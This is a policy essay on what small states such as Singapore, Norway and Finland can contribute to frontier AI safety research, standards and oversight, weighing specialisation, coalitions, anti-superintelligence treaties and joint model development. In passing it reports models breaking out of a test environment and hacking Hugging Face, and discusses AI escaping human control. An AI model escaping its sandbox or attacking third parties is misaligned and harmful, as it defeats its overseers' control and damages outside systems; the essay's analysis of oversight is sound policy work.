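# What small states can contribute to frontier AI safety research and oversight

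## Small states, frontier AI and what counts as leverage

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company or institute that trains such models. Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Singapore, Switzerland, Norway, Finland, Sweden and Denmark have none, but their governments test frontier models, host talks about them, fund safety research, write standards and propose treaties. In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Analysts disagree about how much these efforts make other countries' models safer, partly because the terms "small state" and "influence" are used loosely.

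### What makes a state small

The simplest way to define a small state is by population. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore has chaired since 1992, admits countries of ten million people or fewer. In *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law*, Singapore's then foreign minister, Shanmugam (2012), said that the Forum never asks a member to leave for outgrowing the limit and takes no common negotiating positions. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Small States*, puts the membership at 108, more than half of the UN.

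There is no settled definition of a small state. In *Small States, Great Power?*, Long (2017) found that studies of "small states" had covered countries ranging from island microstates to Turkey and Spain. Political scientists often define smallness by relationship. In *Maximizing Influence by Leading the Council*, Wivel defines a small state as the weaker side of an unequal relationship that it cannot change on its own, so a country can be small in relation to one neighbour and large in relation to another. In another article, *It's not the size, it's the relationship*, Long urges scholars to drop the category and study the relationships.

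Singapore, with about six million people, and Switzerland, with about nine million, fall under the Forum's limit of ten million. Sweden and the United Arab Emirates have outgrown the limit but remain members because the Forum doesn't expel anyone. The Netherlands, with about 18 million, has never qualified. In AI, though, all five are small compared with the United States or China, since none of them can change Washington's or Beijing's decisions on its own. The Netherlands and the UAE are harder to classify as small. Every leading chip factory depends on machines made by one Dutch company, and the think tank ORF Middle East lists the UAE as a middle power, along with Japan, South Korea and India.

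The relational test also classes Germany and Canada as small, so it needs a second criterion based on what the state has to bargain with. A middle power cannot match the United States or China in AI but has a sizeable market, army or industry that it can use in bargaining. A small state has few such assets and cannot change the leading AI powers' decisions on its own. It often, but not always, has fewer than ten million people. The Netherlands is a borderline case between the two.

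### What carries over from the writing on middle powers

The distinction between small states and middle powers matters because most of the literature is about middle powers and defines them broadly. The London think tank Chatham House counts any country that cannot compete with the US and China but still aims to influence how AI develops. Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, includes most advanced economies apart from those two, and AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* names Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. Singapore and Denmark fit the broader of these definitions, but advice written for middle powers may not suit them.

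Arguments about the weakness of middle powers apply even more strongly to small states. Leicht advises middle powers against trying to build frontier models because the gap in energy, chips and talent is too wide. If that is true for Germany, the same advice applies to Finland. In his 2026 Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project*, Gideon Rachman describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

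Arguments that rely on a country's economic or diplomatic strength mostly do not apply to small states. Leicht mainly proposes that a country like Germany or Japan offer the United States a large industrial base in which to use American AI, in return for access to models and chips. Singapore has no industrial base on that scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a joint effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea that would cost several hundred billion dollars. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, the club of large economies, to press for global guardrails, but concedes that it needs the US and China on board. Singapore, by contrast, had to organise a separate group of 30 countries in 2009 to get a better hearing from the G20.

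### Safety research, standards and oversight

AI safety includes three kinds of work, and a state can be good at one and absent from the others. Safety research investigates how models fail and how to make them reliable. Standards are agreed written methods or requirements, such as how to run a test or what a developer should document. They are voluntary until a law, a contract or a large customer requires them. Oversight means that outsiders check how developers build, test and release frontier models, with some consequence if a developer fails the check.

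An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI and researches its risks. Evaluating a model means running structured tests of what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article published on the OECD's AI site in the months after the May 2024 Seoul summit, lists the early ones in Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore. It describes their three main functions as evaluation, basic research and information exchange.

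That list does not include punishment. The article contrasts the institutes with the European Union's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act. An institute that relies on a company's voluntary cooperation may find a serious flaw and still have no power to delay the release. Its work is then research, and perhaps a basis for a standard, but it falls short of oversight. Governments have also changed the institutes' purpose. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026), in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, infer from the timing that the British government wanted to avoid friction with the US government over free speech.

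### Where power over frontier AI sits

Anyone who wants to change how a frontier model is built or released has to use one of a few sources of leverage that someone else already holds.

| Point of control | What its holder can do | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Run, copy, alter or withdraw the model | The developer, unless it publishes them |
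| Compute (specialised chips, with their power and buildings) | Train and run models, or deny others the means | US technology companies; chip suppliers in the US and Taiwan |
| Talent | Build models, and judge whether a test is any good | The US and China |
| Capital | Pay for the next generation of models | US companies and investors |
| Legal jurisdiction | Order a developer to disclose, delay or cut off access | The US and China, over their own developers |
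| Market access | Set conditions for selling in a territory | The largest markets, including the EU |

Model weights are the least restricted resource. Chinese developers publish near-frontier models that, as Brookings notes, cost very little to obtain. A small state can therefore own a good model outright, though not the best American ones.

Compute is far more concentrated, though a country's share depends on whether one counts machines by location or by owner. The research group Epoch AI found that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance was in the United States and 15% in China. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre in a Nordic country may therefore add to that country's share by location and to an American company's share by ownership. Further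 up the supply chain, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Brookings reports that the same five companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. That is roughly 900 times the public investment in Singapore's national AI strategy, a generous one for a small state, which is a little over S$1 billion (about US$785 million) according to RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025). Talent also goes where the money is, and even the British institute, which had hired well from the large AI companies, opened an office in San Francisco to be near the people it needed.

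Legal jurisdiction can override most other forms of leverage, as the United States showed in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts that the developer Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to put Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5, under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order shut out foreign governments, companies and individuals. According to Fortune (2026), it even covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

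The cut-off was short. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Still, although the company owned the weights and wanted the foreign customers, one letter was enough to stop it from serving them, even in the fifteen partner countries.

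Smaller countries place most hope in market access as a point of control. Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* describes smaller democracies as steadily building leverage by setting their own terms for AI companies. Brookings acknowledges that the European market has changed how large US technology companies behave, but Leicht thinks this influence has recently begun to fail. A small EU member cannot use this power alone because, as Wivel explains, most decisions in the EU's Council need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. Norway, Switzerland and Singapore have no vote in the Council.

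### Contribution and leverage

A contribution is something useful that a state supplies, whether or not others can ignore it. Leverage is the power to change another party's decision by giving or withholding something it wants. Writers on the subject often treat contributions as leverage, usually by listing a country's strengths and concluding that it has influence.

Singapore has contributed AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit for AI systems that may make some models safer. But the toolkit is published for anyone to use, so Singapore cannot gain leverage by withholding it, and frontier developers lose nothing they need by ignoring it.

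Long argues that a resource gives its owner power only when the owner has a way of using it on a particular party for a particular end. For decades, the British and American companies that pumped Middle Eastern oil drew more power from it than the states where it was found. Long builds on the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do.

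The best-known case in AI is sobering by that test. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Between 2022 and 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling a slightly older type of machine to China. The Netherlands should have been better able than any other smaller country to bargain with the United States over AI. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK institute, interviewed senior former officials from both sides to find out whether it did.

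There are some signs that the Dutch had leverage. Washington first put controls on its own equipment makers, which a US official publicly called a "down payment". The Dutch then took until June 2023 to impose theirs, and ASML went on shipping under licence while China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Dylan discounts most of this. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington learned of the shipments. None of the former US officials named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back; they mostly cited the value of alliances. Former officials have little motive to admit that an ally worried them, so their word alone would not settle the question. But the outcome also suggests that Dutch leverage was limited, because the Dutch accepted costly controls that they would not have adopted on that timetable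 without American pressure.

The United States held the leverage because its export law can reach goods made abroad with American technology. ASML's machines contain a lot of that technology, including a light source made in San Diego. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives leverage only if the stronger power cannot easily replace the product, would suffer more from losing it than the holder would from withholding it, and cannot retaliate harder than the holder can bear. ASML meets only the first condition, and may not always meet it, since ORF Middle East cites a Reuters report of a Chinese prototype in December 2025.

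The Dutch case counts against RSIS's argument that a small state gains bargaining power by embedding itself more deeply in the AI supply chain, since few countries could be more deeply embedded than the Netherlands. But one case cannot rule out such leverage, and the Dutch were resisting a demand that Washington tied to national security, which is especially hard to do. A small state that asked for less, such as earlier access for its testers, might do better.

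### Three positions

Some argue that each small state should specialise in one or two tasks, such as testing models or hosting talks, and do them so well that developers and great powers come to rely on it. Others argue that small states should combine, because only pooled markets, money and votes can make Washington, Beijing or a frontier developer bargain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes this view as spreading among middle powers. A third group argues that a small state will rarely change what happens abroad and should spend first on national resilience, meaning its ability to withstand AI-enabled attacks, accidents and sudden losses of access.

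These positions rest on different factual assumptions. Specialising makes sense if a state can get deep enough access to test models it does not own, if rivals concede more in talks hosted by a neutral country, and if outsiders can verify the resulting agreements. It also depends on developers using the research that small states can produce with modest budgets and national supercomputers, and adopting the standards those states write. The case for combining depends more on whether declarations, treaties and laws can bind a developer on another continent, and on whether hosting data centres or owning shares gives a state any influence. The fewer of these conditions hold, the stronger the case for focusing on domestic needs.

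## The case for specialising

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, compared AI to aviation in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Singapore builds no aircraft, but millions of people pass through its airport, so its government has to care how Boeing and Airbus make planes, how mechanics maintain them and how controllers manage air traffic. In September 2026, she added that aviation rests on thousands of standards and regulations and that AI will eventually need something similar, so countries should start building their ability to test AI now (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

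A small state does more good by filling a gap that others have left than by running a smaller version of the American or British testing programme. Knowledge of how frontier models fail is scarce and useful to everyone, and producing it depends more on skill and trust than on a country's size. Small governments also decide quickly, and rival powers are willing to deal with them.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

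Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and its supplier cannot prevent anyone from using it. A stable climate is a common example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the knowledge from safety research fits this definition, although the chips, money and researchers needed to produce it do not. If a Finnish laboratory publishes a better way to detect that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, an Indian regulator can use the method without limiting Finland's use of it.

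Markets supply too little AI safety research and oversight. A developer bears the full cost of its safety research while much of the benefit goes to others, and it gains little from publicising its own failures or paying outsiders to look for more. Governments, meanwhile, are tempted to wait for someone else to pay. A small state could help fill the gaps by collecting data on AI incidents, auditing developers from outside, or forecasting what models will soon be able to do. None of this work requires training a frontier model, and a government's findings may be more credible if it has no AI company to protect.

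The same theory, though, suggests that the United States would fund safety research and Singapore would enjoy the results for free. Singapore has less than 0.1% of the world's population, so if the benefits of its research spread evenly, it would pay the full cost and receive less than 0.1% of the benefits. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a great power may gain enough from a public good to pay for it whatever others do.

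Singapore's ministers answer that safety work also benefits the country that does it. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo said that Singapore cannot outspend the biggest spenders on AI and will instead offer an environment of trust, with safety as part of its "value proposition". On this view, the companies and researchers that Singapore attracts will make up for the cost of the work. Teo said that companies should choose their locations on this basis, but she offered no evidence that they do.

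The commercial motive also affects which knowledge a state supplies. It favours work that reassures customers, such as the scheme Teo announced for accrediting private AI testers, which would help a bank or hospital decide which testers to trust. It gives a government less reason to study whether an unreleased model might escape human control, because no local customer is asking for that research. Singapore does support such research, notably through the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety researchers, but the lighthouse argument doesn't explain that support well.

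### Skill, speed and trust

Teo's list of what countries like Singapore can contribute is fairly modest: trusted deployment, governance, cybersecurity, public-sector use and real-world testing in complex cities. A country can do all of these without having a frontier developer, but it still needs experts. Teo told the same audience that governments are "sunk" if they cannot judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. Blomquist and colleagues find that expertise in AI safety remains concentrated in particular institutions and regions. A small state can manage with a small team, but it has to recruit from the same pool as everyone else.

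The claim about speed has better support, at least for some tasks. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein describes working on AI policy in the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people. Officials there can get every relevant decision-maker into one room, try an approach and revise it within months. She contrasts this with the European Union, which set aside roughly €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act and still fell behind. Only 8 of its 27 member states had named a single point of contact, and in May 2026 its institutions provisionally agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

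The comparison somewhat overstates the small jurisdiction's advantage, because the Cayman Islands have no dedicated AI regulator and plan to use existing bodies such as the financial regulator, while the EU is building a system to bind companies across a continent. Speed helps most when a government controls everything the task requires. Singapore was able to pass a law quickly in 2025 that makes online services remove harmful images once notified, but it cannot make an American developer decide sooner whether to let outsiders test its next model.

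Trust is supposed to make up for this lack of control. RSIS describes small states as increasingly accepted "honest brokers" in AI governance, and gives both the Nordic countries and Singapore as examples. Singapore has earned trust by hosting large American and Chinese technology companies and avoiding taking sides, which has won it the nickname "Digital Switzerland". The Nordic countries have earned it through an approach based on human rights and shared values, and Norway, Denmark, Finland and Sweden all belong to NATO. That may make them credible to Canada or Germany, but not neutral in China's view. Estonia, another of RSIS's examples, hosts a NATO cyber defence centre, so it is hard to see it as a broker between the United States and China.

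The most ambitious use of this trust concerns "pacing", or deliberately slowing the rate at which developers make their models more capable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for this, and he and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported placing outside auditors inside their companies. In *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, Richardson and Plueckebaum (2026) welcome the auditors but argue that self-policing cannot resolve the conflict between safety and commercial incentives. A global agreement would need verification methods that all sides trust, and they consider Singapore uniquely placed to help create them. Plueckebaum founded and runs the Singapore AI Safety Hub, so he has a professional stake in the idea. Their proposal is quite different from Teo's accreditation scheme, in which testers would reassure customers in Singapore,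 because a verification system would have to satisfy governments that distrust each other.

### Norm entrepreneurs and niche diplomacy

Political scientists were writing about specialised small states long before frontier AI. They use the term "norm entrepreneur" for an actor that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states should behave. In *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002), Christine Ingebritsen applied the term to Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland. She described them as militarily weak and economically dependent countries that deliberately promoted norms in environmental politics, conflict resolution and aid. *Ideas and Norms in Swedish Peace Policy* (2013) makes a similar case for Sweden and disputes the old saying that strong states do as they will and small ones do as they must.

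Niche diplomacy means concentrating a country's limited diplomatic resources where they are likely to achieve most. Ingebritsen (2006), in *Scandinavia in World Politics*, credits Norway with finding such a niche. Allen Patience also cites Norway in Charles Darwin University's *Political scientist calls for niche diplomacy*, because it had gained influence by concentrating on a particular problem. A state can have a niche without promoting a norm, for example by running a national laboratory that tests models and publishes the results. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders who launched the Call for Control, by contrast, were trying to establish a norm.

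Malta offers an encouraging precedent. In November 1967, three years after independence, its ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that states treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, so that no country could claim it. Malta had roughly 300,000 people and no means of mining the ocean floor. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970, and negotiators wrote it into the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which also provided for an international authority to control mining.

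Malta's success shows that a very small state can put an idea on the agenda and see it become law, but the United States, the country with the most power to ignore that law, voted against the convention and has never joined it. Most other industrial countries joined only after negotiators had changed the mining rules to suit them in 1994. Pardo also had no deep-sea mining industry to oppose him in 1967, whereas anyone proposing limits on AI today faces frontier developers that already have investors, customers and, in Washington, a government that wants them to win.

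Norm entrepreneurs also depend on their reputation. In Dagens Perspektiv's *Norway leads on soft power diplomacy*, the researcher Wunderlich says that small states need an image as a "good international citizen" and must be credible role models. *Fantasy, Distinction, Shame*, a more sceptical study, treats the Nordic reputation for altruism as a brand. A government that cares mainly about its brand may prefer hosting a summit to spending ten years on incident records, even if the records would be more useful.

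### What the niche is for

Advocates of specialising have different goals. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, describes a mainly economic niche. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports his view that Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI capability into economic and social value. He compared this to Singapore's rise as a financial centre, which did not depend on a large domestic market. Safety has a supporting role in this plan because companies and customers need to trust what they use.

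Chatham House's case for specialising has even less to do with safety. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends four paths: specialising, aligning with one superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by mixing suppliers. Specialising here means dominating a segment of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands does through ASML and Taiwan through TSMC. Chatham House advises governments to audit their industries, concentrate investment in one or two areas and be ready to block foreign takeovers. They should then trade their speciality to frontier developers for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Chatham House cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a warning against letting such assets go.

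Safety knowledge is poorly suited to such a trade. A country that publishes its test methods, as happened with AI Verify, has nothing left to withhold. Keeping them secret to bargain with would reduce the benefit that justified the work. Chatham House itself names Singapore and Japan as suited to hedging, not specialising, although it counts leadership in regulation and governance among the strengths that can raise a country's standing.

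### Whether anyone uses the knowledge

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that someone will act on what a small state finds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a jurisdiction without a frontier developer cannot regulate models at the point where companies create them. If Singapore's testers find a flaw in an American model, the developer or the US government decides whether to fix it.

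Neither has committed itself to a particular response. Anthony Tung, a professor at the National University of Singapore, says in *As AI firms call for accountability and limits, an opportunity beckons* (Cher, 2026) that no one has set conditions for when an AI lab should stop or what evidence would allow it to proceed. Developers may also use the knowledge selectively. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also make a model more capable, and a company has an incentive to adopt those first.

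One reply is that demand for safety knowledge can arrive suddenly, so it helps to have the methods ready. The events of summer 2026 support this. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Meta and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own in the next two months. By mid-September Amodei had proposed a three-step plan that began with access for third-party evaluators. Work that had looked academic a year earlier now had possible users, though a company can still ignore the advice of an evaluator it invites in.

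Tan's proposals address that problem more directly. He wants countries to agree on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, which results should trigger extra safeguards, and how to report serious incidents. Agreed thresholds would give test results consequences they now lack. But the thresholds would have to apply to American and Chinese developers to make much difference, and President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown.

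Small states can also look for users at home. Teo often compares AI to an IKEA couch, which the shop tests so that families don't have to. A Singaporean hospital can refuse to buy a system that fails a local test, even if the developer disputes the result, and a regulator can make passing the test a condition of sale. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* includes this kind of leverage in its definition of a middle power, which covers some influence over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate.

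This is probably the best reply available to a small state acting alone, but it covers only products that someone is trying to sell there. The OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing, when no foreign hospital or regulator could have refused them. In her May speech, Teo said that smaller countries may not shape AI development individually, but that together they can influence the norms and standards around it.

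## The case for combining with other states

Singapore, Switzerland, Norway, Finland, Sweden and Denmark together have about as many people as Canada. An alliance of small states alone would amount to one more middle power, so most plans for combining also bring in Europe's large economies, Japan and South Korea. Such a bloc would have a big market, several parts of the chip supply chain and perhaps enough money to train a frontier model. Some supporters want to use these resources to make the United States and China stop developing the most dangerous AI, some to build frontier models jointly, and some to trade cooperation with Washington for guaranteed access.

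### Collective pressure to stop superintelligence

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what happens if AI takes over most AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, and its lead would grow until it could overpower every other country. The paper predicts that without an international agreement to prevent this, the superpowers would race. The race would end with one superpower dominating the world, the losing side attacking while it still can, or the AI escaping human control.

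A country without a frontier developer may side with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if that superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's independence even though nothing would oblige it to. Chatham House treats a similar commitment to one superpower's technology as a reasonable way to get access and security at lower cost. The disagreement is largely about how powerful AI will become. If progress levels off well short of artificial superintelligence, the ally is only getting software and ordinary protection.

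Researchers at two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, want middle powers to refuse the wager and stop anyone from building ASI. They propose a treaty that could start without either superpower:

1. Countries sign, but nothing takes effect until the signatories have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.
2. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, restrict imports of AI services from them, and accept checks on their own AI research.
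3. If a non-member's research crosses an agreed red line, all members respond together. They begin with tighter export controls and can go on to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and may claim a right of self-defence.

The researchers expect the treaty to gain momentum because each new member makes staying outside more disadvantageous. They think one superpower could eventually weaken the other badly just by joining. They would run the checks under rules like those in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how countries that don't trust each other could verify compliance, and sets out a procedure for leaving.

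The population threshold is harder to reach than it looks. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce well over a fifth of world GDP but have only about 9% of the world's people. To reach the threshold, they would also need India, or Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. A state of six million people adds less than 0.1%, so its signature matters mainly as a signal. But signing early is a fairly small burden, because members impose no penalties until the treaty takes effect. Norway and Finland's Call for Control showed that small states will sometimes go first, at least with a statement.

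The drawbacks would come later, once Denmark restricted AI services from non-members. Its hospitals and companies could then lose American models, much as they did under the US export order of June 2026, but this time because of Denmark's own restrictions. The self-defence clause is even more awkward for the Nordic countries. As NATO members, they would have to accept that research in an American data centre can amount to an armed attack by the ally that protects them.

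Members would also be tempted to leave. Leicht objects in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the plan has no off-ramps and offers "great rewards for defection". Washington could offer one member chips and model access for leaving, then make the same offer to the next, without having to confront the whole bloc.

A simple inequality shows why this problem is worse for small states. Suppose that a country's membership lowers the probability of an ASI catastrophe by Δp, and that the catastrophe would cost it L. Other members punish leavers with a penalty P, while a superpower offers a benefit B for leaving. The country does better by staying if

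Δp × L + P > B.

Germany's exit might noticeably weaken the treaty, but Denmark's would hardly affect it unless others followed. Δp is therefore close to zero for Denmark, and the penalty has to provide most of the deterrent. The Conjecture and ControlAI researchers concede that they had no time to address this in their first version, and suggest adding very heavy penalties. They rely mostly on conviction, since a government that expects ASI to end its independence or kill its citizens should be hard to bribe. Conviction raises L, but even a frightened Danish government could conclude that Denmark's exit would make no difference.

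The superpowers may need less pressure than the plan assumes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them towards a moratorium. The model accounts for how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how much harm uncontrolled ASI would do and how uncertain the technology is. If that argument is right, better evidence about the danger might be as effective as an embargo, and even a small state can help to produce that evidence.

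An embargo would also become less effective over time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding supplies, but predicts that the superpower would build its own supply chain within a few years. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) describes a smaller example, in which South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019.

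MIRI argues that a treaty can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. But American companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud, so this argument is much stronger for a coalition that includes the United States. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, by ControlAI's chief executive (Miotti, 2026), also gives the United States a leading role. It asks the United States to ban ASI at home and work with other countries on a treaty, which members would back with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

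### A joint frontier developer

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a company or a foreign government can cut Sweden off if it adopts foreign frontier models, but that Sweden may fall behind economically and militarily if it holds back. Access also gives Sweden no say in how developers train, test and control their models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey therefore want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together.

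*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is a policy memo whose 29 authors include Hatz and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It defines "bridge powers" as countries that have considerable AI talent, data and compute but cannot stay at the frontier alone. The memo compares four ways to get advanced AI: buying access to closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national company, and forming a partnership. In this comparison, only the partnership scores well on performance, sovereignty and cost. The comparison is slightly unfair because the other three options have a track record and the partnership doesn't exist yet.

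The economic argument is fairly strong. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so countries can share that cost and then pay for their own copies. In a memo, Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures may be too low, since the memo also cites Dario Amodei as expecting training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

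A small state could afford its share. Abecassis and colleagues suggest adapting the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members contribute in proportion to their economies. A state with 2% of the partnership's combined income would owe about $400 million for the 2028 cluster, roughly half the public investment in Singapore's national AI strategy. It would have to keep paying, though, because developers soon need a bigger cluster. And if votes were allocated by contribution, it would have 2% of the votes on safety.

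Members could also contribute in kind. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that Sweden could offer plentiful low-carbon power, researchers, and a strong technology and finance sector, while other members provide more chips or specialised data. Sweden's electricity already attracts AI companies. According to interface, a think tank, the French developer Mistral has committed €1.2 billion to a cluster there.

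Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers work in, or originally come from, countries other than the United States and China. The case on talent is weaker than this sounds, because the count includes any European or Canadian who now works for an American company. The partnership would have to persuade many of these researchers to move, and would hope to do so with good salaries, enough computing power and a commitment to responsible development.

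#### Why distributed training matters

Until recently, a developer needed all the chips for a frontier model in one place, because the chips constantly exchange results during training. Distributed training lets data centres in different places work on the same model. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), found that this eases Europe's problems with electricity supply and politics. Electricity companies are more willing to supply several smaller sites than a single enormous one, and the sites can apply for grid connections in different countries at the same time. More governments also get a facility of their own. Countries outside the EU can join more easily too, which matters to Norway and Switzerland.

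Training a model across many sites is partly proven. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example, but a single company coordinated that work. Newer methods make the idea especially attractive for Europe, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the largest models.

Distributed training does not create any chips either. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had operational computing power equal to about 123,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a little under a tenth of the roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe could reach 3.2 million by 2030 if it builds everything now confirmed or likely, and that the United States will have at least 19.4 million.

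Even that may be optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027, but Brookings reports that the European Commission did not open the tender until 30 July 2026. Brookings blames member states for competing over who hosts the computers, who pays and whose national champion leads. Supporters reply that the partnership does not need to match American spending, because Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less. However, keeping up is harder than coming close once, and the memo itself says that a partnership will probably need much more investment to keep up.

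#### Retaliation and the risk of another racer

The chips would also be mostly American, as Abecassis and colleagues admit in their notes. A project meant to reduce dependence on the United States would therefore start with a purchase that the US government can block. Renting chips abroad might not help, since the US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to American technology, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026).

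Brookings expects even a carefully presented coalition to provoke a reaction, such as new licence conditions on chips or pressure through security ties. It cites a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter concerns Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include the EU. It tells governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint frontier developer.

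Brookings recommends preparing for such pressure by stockpiling chips, buying from more suppliers and using software that can move between cloud providers. Small members would still be the easiest targets. Denmark, for example, relies on American protection that it could not replace, and the partnership could fairly easily find another source for what Denmark contributes.

Some safety advocates have a different objection, that a new frontier developer adds another competitor to the race. Leicht mentions this only to dismiss it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not put safety first by default, but argue that it would face less commercial pressure and that democratic governments might care more about trustworthiness. Abecassis and colleagues hope that it would make other developers compete for researchers by behaving responsibly. But they also promise members stronger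 militaries and more competitive industries, and governments that join for those reasons will want to keep up with the United States and China. A small state that cares mainly about safety would need the founding agreement to specify when the partnership must stop training a model, because it could not win that argument later with 2% of the votes.

### Bargaining for access and restraint

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson advises middle powers against building frontier models because they are unlikely to catch up with the United States. Davidson assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, after which the United States could dominate the world economy and no longer need its allies. For now, it needs them to compete with China, and Davidson wants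 middle powers to use that leverage while it lasts.

In the first stage of the plan, the states keep as much economic and military power as they can. Above all, they insist on access to frontier AI on the same terms as American companies. They can make themselves useful by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and supporting American foreign policy. If the United States still refuses, they threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches", which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

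Access could be enough to keep these countries prosperous if AI companies capture only a small part of the value AI creates. The rest would go to whoever owns the factories, expertise and trusted brands that AI has to work with, and most of these are outside the United States. Sweden, with its large manufacturers, would gain more from this than a country that mostly sells office work.

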